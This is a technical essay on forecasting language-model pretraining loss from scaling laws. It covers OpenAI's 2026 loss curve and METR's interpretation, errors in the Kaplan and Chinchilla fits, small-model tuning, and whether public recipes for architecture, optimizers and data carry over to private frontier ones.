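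The ratio of seven is much less certain than the acceleration itself. METR gives a range of roughly four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. The range is wide because the old rate, which is the ratio's denominator, is very small. With the new rate held at 0.156 per year, an old rate of 0.039 gives a ratio of four, and 0.016 gives ten.

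The old rate is also an average of two different periods. On METR's first line, the loss falls by about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026, which is less than the 0.08 drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The years before 2026 therefore look more like one early drop and a long plateau than a slow decline. Starting the series at GPT-4 would probably give a flatter first line and a higher ratio.

Other choices lower the ratio, such as counting only models that set a new record low loss. GPT-4.5 already had a loss of 0.876 in February 2025. Among record-setting models, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.018 per year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and by about 0.07 per year from GPT-4.5 to the model at 0.76. The ratio is then roughly four, and the break comes a year earlier.

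The steep line covers only about nine months, and release dates only roughly indicate when OpenAI trained a model. A slope of 0.156 per year gives a total fall of 0.117 over nine months. If release delays differed enough that those nine months represented seven or eleven months of progress, the slope would be 0.20 or 0.13 per year.

METR later added Anthropic's curve to its post. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. METR thinks part of the difference may come from the earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat while Anthropic's kept falling.

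Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) nor METR's capability index, which both measure finished models, shows a corresponding break. In a research note of December 5, which METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offer a possible explanation. Models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason at length, and progress in that skill raises benchmark scores even when the base model barely changes. OpenAI's progress has come from better base models and better use of tokens in different proportions over time. This fits Epoch AI's finding about the earlier period, when ECI rose faster alongside reasoning models and RL while OpenAI's loss hardly changed. The explanation remains a hypothesis, but a forecaster who measured progress by the loss curve alone would have been wrong in both periods.

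### Disputes over the measurement

OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out dataset is small. This makes every loss noisier, but all 13 models predict the same code, so comparing them partly cancels out the effect of an unusually difficult file. If the difference in loss between two models has a standard deviation of 1 across tokens, then with 10,000 independent tokens the standard error of the average difference is 1/√10,000, or 0.01. Neighboring tokens are not independent, so the true error would be larger, perhaps several times larger. Noise of that size could easily hide the real order of GPT-4, GPT-4o and o3, but it could hardly produce a fall of 0.15 spread over a series of successive models.

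The change of tokenizer is a more serious problem for the flat years. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer, which has about 100,000 tokens, and OpenAI switched to o200k, which has about twice as many, for GPT-4o. Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. A larger vocabulary has longer tokens, which are harder to predict, so an uncorrected chart would make GPT-4o and its successors look worse than they were. If o200k split the test code into 3 percent fewer tokens, for example, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would correspond to 0.904 × 0.97 = 0.877 per cl100k token, a clear improvement on GPT-4.

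OpenAI may well have made this correction, which only requires dividing each model's total loss by the number of characters or bytes in the text instead of by the number of tokens its tokenizer produces. If it didn't, part of the plateau is an artifact and METR's ratio is too high. But a tokenizer switch in 2024 can't explain a fall that began in 2026, unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the graph's overall shape is a measurement artifact. Don't Worry About the Vase calls this unlikely but possible. A change in the training data could produce such an artifact. OpenAI tests its base models only on code, so a model trained on a larger share of code would score better even if it were no better at predicting history books or medical papers. Raschka lists the share of code in the training mix among the unglamorous decisions that still bring gains in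 pretraining. If OpenAI raised that share in early 2026, the loss on its codebase would have dropped for a reason largely unrelated to general intelligence.

The results in mathematics are weak evidence against this. A model that had only improved at code probably wouldn't have produced them, but RL may account for much of that ability. Anthropic's curve doesn't settle the matter either, because Anthropic also measures loss on its own code, and two companies selling coding tools could have shifted their training data in the same direction in the same year. OpenAI could answer the objection by scoring the same 13 models on a second private dataset of ordinary prose that contains no code. If the curve still broke in February 2026, a change in the training mix would be an unlikely explanation.

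### A lasting change or a late catch-up

gw accepts the measurements and disputes what they mean. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and during that time its research results and its supply of chips kept growing. Then came a model known as Spud, around March 2026, close to METR's break. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By gw's estimate, another five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, while outsiders usually put the length of the largest training runs at three or four months. That would have left OpenAI time to fix its problems with pretraining, apply what it had learned and train one or more larger models on computing power that it had not used before.

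On this account, human researchers made ordinary progress that became public all at once. gw calls this explanation "the null hypothesis to beat", without claiming that it is definitely true, and faults Cotra and colleagues for leaving it out.

From GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, OpenAI's loss fell by 0.15 in about three and a half years, or roughly 0.04 per year. If 2026 was a catch-up, this average is a better guide than the newer rate of 0.156 per year, and the loss would be about 0.72 a year later. If the newer rate continues, the loss would be about 0.60. OpenAI would reach 0.70, the upper edge of Pachocki's window, in less than five months at the newer rate and in about a year and a half at the average rate.

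Anthropic's curve partly tests gw's explanation. A problem specific to OpenAI should not have made Anthropic's loss fall faster at about the same time, yet METR thinks Anthropic's loss did. But Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 and its acceleration is less clear, as one would expect if a large part of OpenAI's break came from its own stalled years. Most likely, both companies share a smaller acceleration, which OpenAI's catch-up exaggerates. The evidence for a shared acceleration is still thin, because some of it comes from Anthropic's internal models and the sharp drop at the end is a single model from November.

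OpenAI's internal model has a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, so if OpenAI was catching up, it had not finished by November. One more data point isn't enough to establish whether the decline will last. A backlog of research and idle chips would eventually run out, and the curve would then bend back toward the slower rate, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how large the backlog was.

### What the two companies still keep private

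Both charts have dates on the horizontal axis. A scaling law needs training compute on that axis, and neither company disclosed the compute behind each point. After OpenAI's release, Raschka said he would still love to see the same plot with training FLOPs. Anthropic has added only that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which gives an upper limit for those models but not the values needed to plot them.

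Without compute figures, nobody can tell from a loss curve whether the loss fell because of a larger training run or a better recipe. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, thinks that a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from gains in compute efficiency. If that holds for OpenAI's base models, the loss fell mostly because OpenAI used compute more efficiently. If OpenAI instead trained its 2026 models with many times more compute, the recipe may have changed little, and further progress would depend on how quickly the company can buy chips.

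The irreducible loss is missing too, and it matters more than one might expect. The formula L(C) = aC^(−b) + c from the standard scaling law gives the increase in compute that would lower the loss from L₁ to L₂ with an unchanged recipe:

C₂/C₁ = ((L₁ − c)/(L₂ − c))^(1/b)

The table applies this to GPT-4 at 0.91 and the 2026 model at 0.76. The exponent of 0.176 comes from the public C4 fit, and the three values for c, the irreducible loss on OpenAI's code, are invented.

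| Assumed irreducible loss | Reducible loss of GPT-4 | Reducible loss of the 2026 model | Increase in compute with an unchanged recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 5 times |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 13 times |
| 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 43 times |

The same published fall in loss could therefore reflect five times the compute or more than forty times. The real exponent for OpenAI's recipe may also differ from 0.176, which would widen the range further. Readers of the 2023 GPT-4 chart could at least estimate the exponent and the irreducible loss, because OpenAI showed compute as a fraction of GPT-4's. In that respect the 2026 release is less useful for forecasting, even though it covers many more models and gives their actual losses.

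Neither company showed any predictions, so the charts don't show whether curves fitted to small runs predict the loss of frontier runs, which is the first premise of a public forecast. OpenAI may have expected a loss of 0.76 before it trained that model, or the result may have surprised its researchers. OpenAI's chart also leaves out any runs the company abandoned, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI tried and failed to train better base models in the flat years or hardly tried.

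Finally, the test code is private, so outsiders can't run an open-weight model on it to see where that model would fall on OpenAI's scale. OpenAI could run such models itself without releasing the code. Developers have disclosed the size and training data of some open-weight models, and 6ND gives their training compute. If OpenAI published the losses of a few of these models on its codebase, forecasters would have the first points on its scale with known training compute.

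## Predicting the loss of a large run from small ones

Two of the best-known papers on scaling fitted curves to small language models and drew conflicting advice from them about large ones. On the 2020 fit by Kaplan and colleagues, a developer with 1,000 times more compute should train a model about 155 times larger on only 6.5 times more text. On the 2022 fit by Hoffmann and colleagues, size and text should both grow about 32 times. Developers followed the earlier advice at first and so used vast amounts of compute inefficiently, according to Pearce and Song (2024) in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*.

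The first premise of a public forecast is that curves fitted to small runs predict the loss of large ones. Kaplan and colleagues' curves described their own small runs well, but problems arose when other people extrapolated them.

### Why the two papers disagreed

Kaplan and colleagues found that the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute, while Hoffmann and colleagues found that it grows as C^0.50. Pearce and Song trace most of the difference to how each team counted parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues included embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model stores for each token in its vocabulary, and Kaplan and colleagues left them out.

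In a large model this hardly matters, but in a small one the embeddings can outweigh everything else. Pearce and Song approximate the relationship, using the models in the Chinchilla study, as:

total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

N is the parameter count without embeddings. If N is 1 million, the embeddings add 4.7 million parameters and make up 83 percent of the total. If N is 1 billion, they add 47 million, which is less than 5 percent. From the smaller model to the larger, N grows 1,000 times, but the total grows only about 180 times. A given reduction in loss therefore seems to need a much bigger increase in model size when size is measured the 2020 way, and under the fitted curve, size must grow faster to keep pace with data.

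To test this, Pearce and Song used Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula to generate artificial training curves for 20 models in the 2020 size range, then analyzed them without counting embedding parameters. The exponent was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which version of the formula's constants they used. They also trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. These runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when embeddings were counted and 0.74 when they were not. This is strong evidence because only the definition of size changed between the two results.

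Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the learning-rate schedule for the discrepancy. But when Pearce and Song switched their tiny models from the 2020 schedule to the 2022 one, the exponent rose from 0.46 to 0.49, a small change in the wrong direction. Other researchers give more weight to how the models were trained. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2024 Porian and colleagues traced the discrepancy to several choices, including how embeddings were counted, the length of the warmup (the initial phase, when the learning rate rises) and whether researchers retuned the settings for each model size. All of these choices affect small models most.

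Pearce and Song give the exponents for how fast loss falls with compute as 0.057 for the 2020 paper and 0.178 for the 2022 one. (The 0.050 quoted earlier is another estimate from the 2020 paper, for compute that a developer allocates optimally.) The threefold gap doesn't necessarily mean the papers disagree, because the exponents belong to different formulas. Kaplan and colleagues left out the irreducible loss, so their formula needs a smaller exponent to fit the same points.

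For the made-up ladder from the C4 constants, a power law with no irreducible loss, drawn through the first and last runs (10¹⁹ and 10²¹ FLOP), has an exponent of 0.049 and misses the middle run's loss by only 0.04. At 10²⁴ FLOP it predicts a loss of 1.67, while the curve that generated the points gives 2.01.

### The errors in Chinchilla's own fit

The 2022 paper's advice has held up much better than its constants. In a 2024 replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed part of the paper's data and refitted the formula for L(N,D) to it. Their constants differed substantially from the published ones, and the published curve did not fit the reconstructed data adequately. The table compares the two fits, using the constants Pearce and Song list. The last two rows are calculated from those constants.

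| | Published fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Size exponent, α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| Data exponent, β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Best model for Chinchilla's compute budget | 40 billion parameters, 2.4 trillion tokens | 72 billion parameters, 1.3 trillion tokens |
| Lowest loss at 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.79 | 1.88 |

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best model size in three ways and trained Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. The refit gives almost exactly that combination as optimal, so the correction removes an inconsistency from their paper and supports its main conclusion.

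The table gives less reason for confidence in forecasts of loss. Although the published and refit constants come from the same experiments, the published ones predict that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would reach a loss that no amount of compute could reach under the refit. The two forecasts for that run differ by about 0.09, more than the 0.08 reduction the refit predicts from raising compute a hundredfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

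This came from a small mistake. Hoffmann and colleagues gave their fitting program the average error per run when it needed the sum. The program adjusts the constants until further changes barely improve its error score. Averaging made every improvement look small, so the program stopped too early. This account comes from DeepTech's *翁荔最新博文深度拆解Scaling Laws* (2026), a Chinese news article about a blog post by Lilian Weng, a former OpenAI vice president who co-founded Thinking Machines Lab. The article also attributes some error to Hoffmann and colleagues reporting figures to only two significant digits. For example, rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the data term for Chinchilla by 15 percent and the predicted loss by about 0.02.

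Besiroglu and colleagues also found the published confidence intervals implausibly narrow. This may be the most serious fault for forecasting, because a reader in 2022 could not have known how uncertain the constants were.

### How fitting choices change the forecast

Even when researchers make no mistakes, their many defensible choices can lead to different curves. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveys the literature and finds that papers differ in the equation they fit, the way they train the models and the method they use to find the constants. Any of these differences can change a paper's conclusions, including how many tokens per parameter it recommends.

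*Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) includes a simulation in which, according to DeepTech, readers can change how precisely the losses are recorded, how noisy they are and which range of runs goes into the fit, then watch the extrapolated curve move. The simulation shows that small changes to these inputs can produce completely different resource forecasts, but because it is a simulation, it gives little indication of how large such errors are in any particular study.

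More runs won't fix every error, either. Many developers look for the best model size by fixing a compute budget, training models of several sizes with it, and fitting a parabola to their losses. They take the parabola's lowest point as the best size, then repeat this at several budgets to see how the best size changes with compute. Open Athena's *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* tests the method on artificial data with no noise and still finds systematic errors. The true curve is lopsided whenever size and data have different exponents, but a parabola is symmetrical, so its lowest point can be in the wrong place. The error depends on which model sizes the researchers train, and it affects choices such as how much data to prepare for a large run.

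A formula can fit the available runs closely and still predict poorly far outside their range. *Skaling* (2026) tested Hoffmann and colleagues' formula on a collection of training runs called Farseer. The formula had an R² of 0.995, where 1 is a perfect fit, but its error score was 0.77 for new runs inside the fitted range and 2.46 for runs far outside it. Fitting the formula to only an L-shaped selection of the runs raised the error far outside the range to 9.82.

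*Skaling* proposes a formula in which the effects of size and data interact, as they did in the 2020 paper, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues add them. With the L-shaped selection of runs, the new formula's error far outside the range was only 1.57. With the full set it was 2.32, hardly better than the error of the Hoffmann formula. So the choice of formula matters most when researchers have few runs to fit, as is usual near the top of a ladder.

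The standard formula also assumes unlimited fresh text. *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) fits a different formula for developers who must reuse the same text many times. It adds a term that raises the predicted loss for overfitting (memorizing the training text and so doing worse on new text) and one that lowers it for averaging the predictions of several models. For 5 trillion tokens, Chinchilla's rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives a model of 250 billion parameters. At 10²⁹ FLOP, the new formula gives nearly 7,000 times as many, counting all the models being averaged.

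That formula has 14 constants to fit, and 10²⁹ FLOP is far more compute than a small lab can use in any experiment. Vegesna and colleagues report that their rule for choosing training settings stayed close to optimal at 16 times the compute used in the fit, which is a useful check but covers only a small part of the gap to 10²⁹ FLOP. The figure of 7,000 is best treated as a consequence of the formula. Even so, it shows that how large a model should be is again an open question for developers who run short of text.

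### Tuning the small models

Lourie and colleagues, a team from Meta and New York University, argue that most small-scale studies fail simply because the models are poorly tuned. Every training run has settings, or hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and batch size. Small models are very sensitive to them, so a researcher who tries only a few combinations gets losses that reflect luck as much as model size. Lourie and colleagues think this explains why Li and colleagues concluded that scaling laws based on models with 100 million parameters or fewer are unreliable.

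They fitted curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, used models with 67 to 134 million for validation, and tested the curves on models with 268 million. With 4 combinations of settings per model size, they could see no scaling law. With 16, they still couldn't estimate one reliably. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated weakly, and it became accurate only with 256.

Good settings are rarer in small models than in larger ones. Among 4-million-parameter models with randomly chosen settings, 7.9 percent came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss. At 134 million parameters, the share was 28.1 percent. Four random tries would therefore all miss that range 72 percent of the time for the smaller model and 27 percent of the time for the larger one. The range is also wide. For a four-character token, 0.1 bits per character is a loss difference of about 0.28 nats,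 several times larger than the gains a forecaster cares about.

Uneven tuning changes the shape of the fitted curve because it raises the losses of the smallest models most. If a badly chosen learning rate had given the smallest run in the made-up ladder a loss of 3.00 instead of 2.95, the curve would drop more steeply at first and flatten earlier. The estimated irreducible loss would rise from 1.87 to 2.01, and the forecast for 10²⁴ FLOP from 2.01 to 2.08. A forecaster would wrongly conclude that the gains from scaling were nearly exhausted.

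Models this small can be tuned carefully because each run takes little compute. A 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on a single GPU. If data grows in proportion to model size, the compute for one billion-parameter run is enough for 1,024 runs with 34 million parameters or 65,536 runs with 4 million. Other refinements helped less or only made an already visible law clearer. Choosing separate settings for each combination of size and data halved the squared error on the test models, and letting the learning rate decay cut it by 98 percent.

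Lourie and colleagues counted parameters in six ways, with and without embeddings, and every count gave a reasonable scaling law. This seems to conflict with the explanation of the 2020 error, since Pearce and Song had found that the count changes the exponent from about 0.5 to about 0.75. Both findings can be right, because a curve drawn with either definition can predict the loss of a somewhat larger model, but the best split between model size and data, extrapolated over many orders of magnitude, depends heavily on the definition.

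Lourie and colleagues found that, even with good tuning, the curves from their small models extrapolated well across only about one order of magnitude. They then made several independent fits, each based on 128 runs at four sizes from 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data but spread apart further out, because the estimates of irreducible loss varied widely. A small model's loss is so far above the irreducible loss that it gives little information about where the curve will flatten.

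### Predictions checked against larger runs

In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) used open models and data to test whether small runs can predict the loss of a large one. They fitted their curve to five runs, the largest of which trained a 411-million-parameter model using about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

The small runs were used to predict the loss of two much larger ones. One trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens, close to the best split of its compute between parameters and tokens. The other trained a model with only 1.4 billion parameters on 900 billion tokens, or 32 times as many tokens per parameter. Developers often train small models this long because smaller models are cheaper to use afterwards. Both predictions were off by 0.7 percent.

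| Test | Compute of the predicted run (FLOP) | Extrapolation factor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 7.4 billion parameters | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 8 | On the predicted curve |
| Gadre and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters | 5.7 × 10²¹ | About 280 | 0.7 percent error |
| Gadre and colleagues, 1.4 billion parameters | 7.5 × 10²¹ | About 370 | 0.7 percent error |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Not disclosed | At least 10,000 | "High accuracy" |

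The extrapolation factors for the two runs by Gadre and colleagues are calculated from model size and tokens. Gadre and colleagues describe the longer prediction as 300-fold because they divide by the combined compute of all five fitted runs. The test in the first row comes from *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), in which Chen, Vegesna and colleagues trained a model with a new architecture using eight times the largest compute in their fit.

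These successes were somewhat easier to achieve than a forecast made in advance. Gadre and colleagues first trained 435 small models to find good configurations. They dropped the models in one range of compute because those models did better than the trend, then picked four configurations that closely tracked the rest. They give a plausible reason for this: the dropped models had been trained for more update steps than their neighbors. Still, removing points that don't fit makes it easier to get a smooth curve. The 300-fold figure also leaves out the compute used in this search.

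They also looked for cases where their method would fail. Models trained with only 5 tokens per parameter did not follow the trend. For models trained on C4, which is filtered for English, predictions of the loss on computer code were often far off, though predictions for German text worked. A curve can therefore be reliable for one kind of text but fail for another that is rare in the training data.

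No open test in the table extrapolates by nearly as large a factor as OpenAI's prediction for GPT-4, and outsiders can't repeat that prediction. The open tests also used little compute in absolute terms. A forecast from 7.5 × 10²¹ to 10²⁶ FLOP would have to extrapolate by another factor of about 13,000.

### What a small error in the exponent costs

Suppose two teams fit curves that agree exactly at 10¹⁹ FLOP. One has an exponent of 0.050 and the other 0.055, a difference that could easily come from one of the fitting choices above. At a higher compute C, the ratio of their reducible losses is:

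(C/10¹⁹)^(−0.005)

At 10²⁶ FLOP, compute has grown by seven orders of magnitude and the ratio is 10^(−0.035), or 0.923, so the steeper curve gives a reducible loss about 8 percent lower. To reach that loss on the shallower curve, a developer would need about five times as much compute (10^(0.035/0.050) = 10^0.7).

| Extrapolation from 10¹⁹ FLOP to | Difference in reducible loss | Equivalent difference in compute |
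|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.1 percent | 1.3 times |
| 10²² | 3.4 percent | 2.0 times |
| 10²⁴ | 5.6 percent | 3.2 times |
| 10²⁶ | 7.7 percent | 5.0 times |

The last column depends only on the relative error in the exponent. The exponents here differ by 10 percent, and 10 percent of seven orders of magnitude is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five. Exponents of 0.176 and 0.194 would give the same factor, although the reducible losses would then differ by about 25 percent.

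Real fits can differ by more than this. The published Chinchilla constants give an exponent of 0.155 for reducible loss against compute, and the refit gives 0.178. The two curves also have different irreducible losses, so both can fit the small runs acceptably but predict different losses for a large one.

A small percentage error in the predicted total loss can correspond to a large error in compute. On the C4 curve, a 0.7 percent error at 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOP is equivalent to misjudging compute by about 30 percent. At 10²⁶ FLOP, where most of the remaining loss is irreducible, the same error is equivalent to misjudging compute by a factor of three or four. A forecast of a frontier model's loss could therefore look accurate and still be nearly useless for deciding whether the next tenfold increase in compute is worth buying.

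Public work supports the general form of the curve, in which reducible loss falls roughly as a power of compute when researchers keep the recipe and data fixed and tune the small runs well. Open tests confirm this over a few hundredfold increase in compute. The 2020 error is consistent with this form, since the later formula reproduces the 2020 result when researchers count parameters as the 2020 work did. The constants are much less certain, especially the irreducible loss.

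That uncertainty can even reverse a comparison between two recipes. Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put the normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a network in a stable range. When they allowed each design its own irreducible loss, they predicted that the design that did worse in their experiments would overtake the other at model sizes beyond those they tested. They predicted no such reversal when they assumed the same irreducible loss for both. They preferred the design that did better near the sizes they tested, which is sensible for an engineer choosing the next model but doesn't settle which design is better at much larger sizes.

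A frontier developer can avoid much of this problem by training larger models before it makes a forecast. If its largest fitted run used 10²⁵ FLOP and its exponent is wrong by 10 percent, the error in its forecast for 10²⁶ FLOP is equivalent to misjudging the compute by a factor of about 1.3. For an outsider with the same error in the exponent and a largest run of 10²² FLOP, that factor is about 2.5, even if the private recipe scales exactly like the public one.

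## Whether results from public training recipes hold for private ones

Frontier developers probably have better training recipes than any public one, and a forecaster can allow for that. The second premise of a public forecast is only that public and private recipes improve with compute in the same way. This premise still holds if a private recipe is three times as efficient as a public one, provided that the ratio is the same in small runs and frontier runs.

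### Constant and changing multipliers

A compute-efficiency multiplier can vary with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a function of compute, f(C). If the old recipe uses compute C, the new one reaches the same result with C/f(C).

Suppose that both recipes follow L(C) with the same irreducible loss, and that the old recipe has exponent b and the new one b′. Setting the two losses equal gives:

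f(C) = k × C^(1 − b/b′)

where k is a constant. If the exponents are equal, the power is zero and the multiplier is k at every scale. If the new recipe has a larger exponent, its advantage grows with compute. The difference can be small: for an advantage that grows as C^0.1, b′ has to be about 11 percent larger than b, or 0.196 where the C4 curve has 0.176.

The table starts from a threefold advantage at 10¹⁹ FLOP. If that advantage grows with compute C as C^0.1, it reaches 3 × 10^0.7, or about fifteenfold, when compute increases by seven orders of magnitude.

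| Compute of the old recipe (FLOP) | Constant advantage | Grows as C^0.1 | Shrinks as C^(−0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10²² | 3 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| 10²⁴ | 3 | 9.5 | 0.95 |
| 10²⁶ | 3 | 15 | 0.6 |

In the last column, the new recipe loses its advantage at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP and performs worse than the old one with more compute than that. Nobody could distinguish these three recipes using a single experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

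If private recipes have a constant advantage in compute efficiency, forecasts from public results lose little accuracy. The advantage shifts the private curve sideways on a logarithmic compute axis, and researchers could calculate the shift from one frontier model whose loss and compute are known. They could then use the public exponent to predict the next model's loss. If the advantage changes with compute, the public exponent is also wrong, but the error is small over short extrapolations. From 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, an advantage that grows as C^0.1 increases by a factor of only 1.26.

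### Changes of architecture

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical analysis of 230 published models, estimated that better algorithms made pretraining about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain this well-known estimate.

Researchers began with a small transformer and removed modern improvements one at a time, such as newer activation functions and ways of encoding word order. Most of these improvements were worth less than a factor of two, and their gains overlapped. Together with the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, they gave a multiplier of 7.9, while multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7.

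That left most of the 22,000 unexplained, so Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29 times as efficient at reaching 2.5. They extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training budget, and got a multiplier of 352 for the move from LSTMs to early transformers. Splitting compute between parameters and data as Hoffmann and colleagues advised added a factor of 3.7, and everything else added a factor of 2.6. The total is about 3,360, and the move to transformers and the new compute split account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same decade of progress may have been worth only a factor of 20. Between those two budgets, the total multiplier grows roughly as C^0.36, much faster than in the table above.

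Another comparison gives more support to public forecasts. A modern transformer and one with four later improvements removed had almost identical scaling exponents. If a frontier developer's private recipe is a transformer with many more improvements of this kind, its scaling curve should run parallel to the public one.

The large multipliers are extrapolated from very small models, the largest with 29 million parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, training that model takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation spans a more than 100,000-fold increase in compute. Researchers have also put far less effort into tuning LSTMs for scale than into tuning transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings could narrow the gap. When they made the difference in exponents 25 percent larger or smaller, the two big changes still accounted for most of the gain, but the exact multipliers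 are much less certain.

Gundlach and colleagues also point out that an innovation of this sort may seem only modestly helpful, or even harmful, in small experiments. Outsiders with small budgets would then discard it, while a company that could afford larger tests would keep it. If a frontier developer has found a successor to the transformer, public experiments are a poor way to find out.

Work on model growth suggests that scaling exponents can also change within the transformer family. Chen and colleagues started training with a shallower network and deepened it partway through by copying some of its layers. This reduced the compute needed, relative to a standard transformer, by a factor of 1.30 at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 1.55 at 10²⁰ FLOP. On a second dataset, they measured a factor of 1.6 at 10²⁰ FLOP and projected 2.7 at 10²⁵ FLOP.

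These figures imply an advantage that grows as about C^0.04, so increasing C by seven orders of magnitude would not quite double it. The projection also assumes that all the designs share the irreducible loss fitted to the standard transformer, and such an assumption can change which of two designs is projected to do better at large scale. It may matter more that the effect is easy to miss. When Chen and colleagues gave a simpler variant of their design the standard transformer's settings, the variant's improvement in the exponent disappeared.

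### The dispute over optimizers

Two careful studies of the same optimizers reached opposite conclusions about scale. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models. It adjusts each parameter separately, while newer optimizers such as Muon and SOAP adjust each matrix of parameters as a whole. The inventors of these newer optimizers have often reported that they need half as much training as AdamW.

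*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Many of the speedups claimed for the alternatives came from comparing them with a badly tuned AdamW. For a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. The best alternatives were about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW for the smallest models, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon, one of the alternatives, would end up slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

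*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found no such decline. Muon, SOAP and a third optimizer, Shampoo, kept a speedup of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The difference came from the paper's rules for adjusting the learning rate and weight decay (which keeps parameters from growing too large) as the network gets wider. With the wrong rules, the speedup vanished quickly as models grew.

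Qiu and colleagues suspect that gains shrank in earlier work because settings were scaled poorly. Wen and colleagues used a fitted formula to extrapolate their settings to the largest models, and checked it against a full search at 1.2 billion parameters. The formula's settings came within 0.003 of the best loss. But they ran that check for AdamW and not for Muon, so if the formula chose worse settings for Muon, Muon's advantage would have looked smaller than it was. Qiu and colleagues' explanation is therefore more convincing at these sizes, though neither study went beyond 1.4 billion parameters.

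Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, trained its trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 with a variant of the Muon optimizer, which suggests that the company expected Muon's gain to hold at that scale. The choice doesn't show how large the gain was, since a company can adopt an optimizer for other reasons, such as stability.

The same published optimizer can have a constant multiplier in one laboratory and a shrinking one in another. A forecaster would therefore need to know not only which optimizer a frontier developer uses, but also the developer's rules for scaling the settings. Developers keep that kind of detail private.

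### Progress from data

Training data may be a bigger source of efficiency than either architecture or optimizers. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026) by varying the data and the model recipe separately. They chose an open model recipe and a public text collection to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of the two. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the data from OpenWebText, a small collection of pages linked from Reddit, to heavily filtered collections such as UltraFineWeb.

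Losses are not comparable between models that learned from different text, so the comparison used scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, with runs repeated on different random seeds to reduce noise. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data gave a gain of a factor of 12.0, and six years of better models gave a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, since adding a data effect to a model effect explained 88 percent of the variance in scores.

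Patel and Han give good reasons to doubt that the factor of 12 holds at the frontier. A small model has little capacity, so every poor document displaces something useful, while a large model may have room for both. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a large run would have to repeat many times. They add that frontier developers train on up to 100 times more tokens than the Chinchilla rule recommends for a model's size, which makes the shortage worse. If the factor did hold at the frontier, public forecasts would be less reliable, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose almost nothing about their training data.

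But newer text collections are also much larger, so the frontier advantage from data compared with 2019 could be far more than twelvefold, even if the part that comes from careful filtering shrinks. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens. OpenWebText has about 9 billion, so the experiment measured mostly the quality of the data. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP at the same ratio needs about 18 trillion tokens and would have to go through OpenWebText some 2,000 times.

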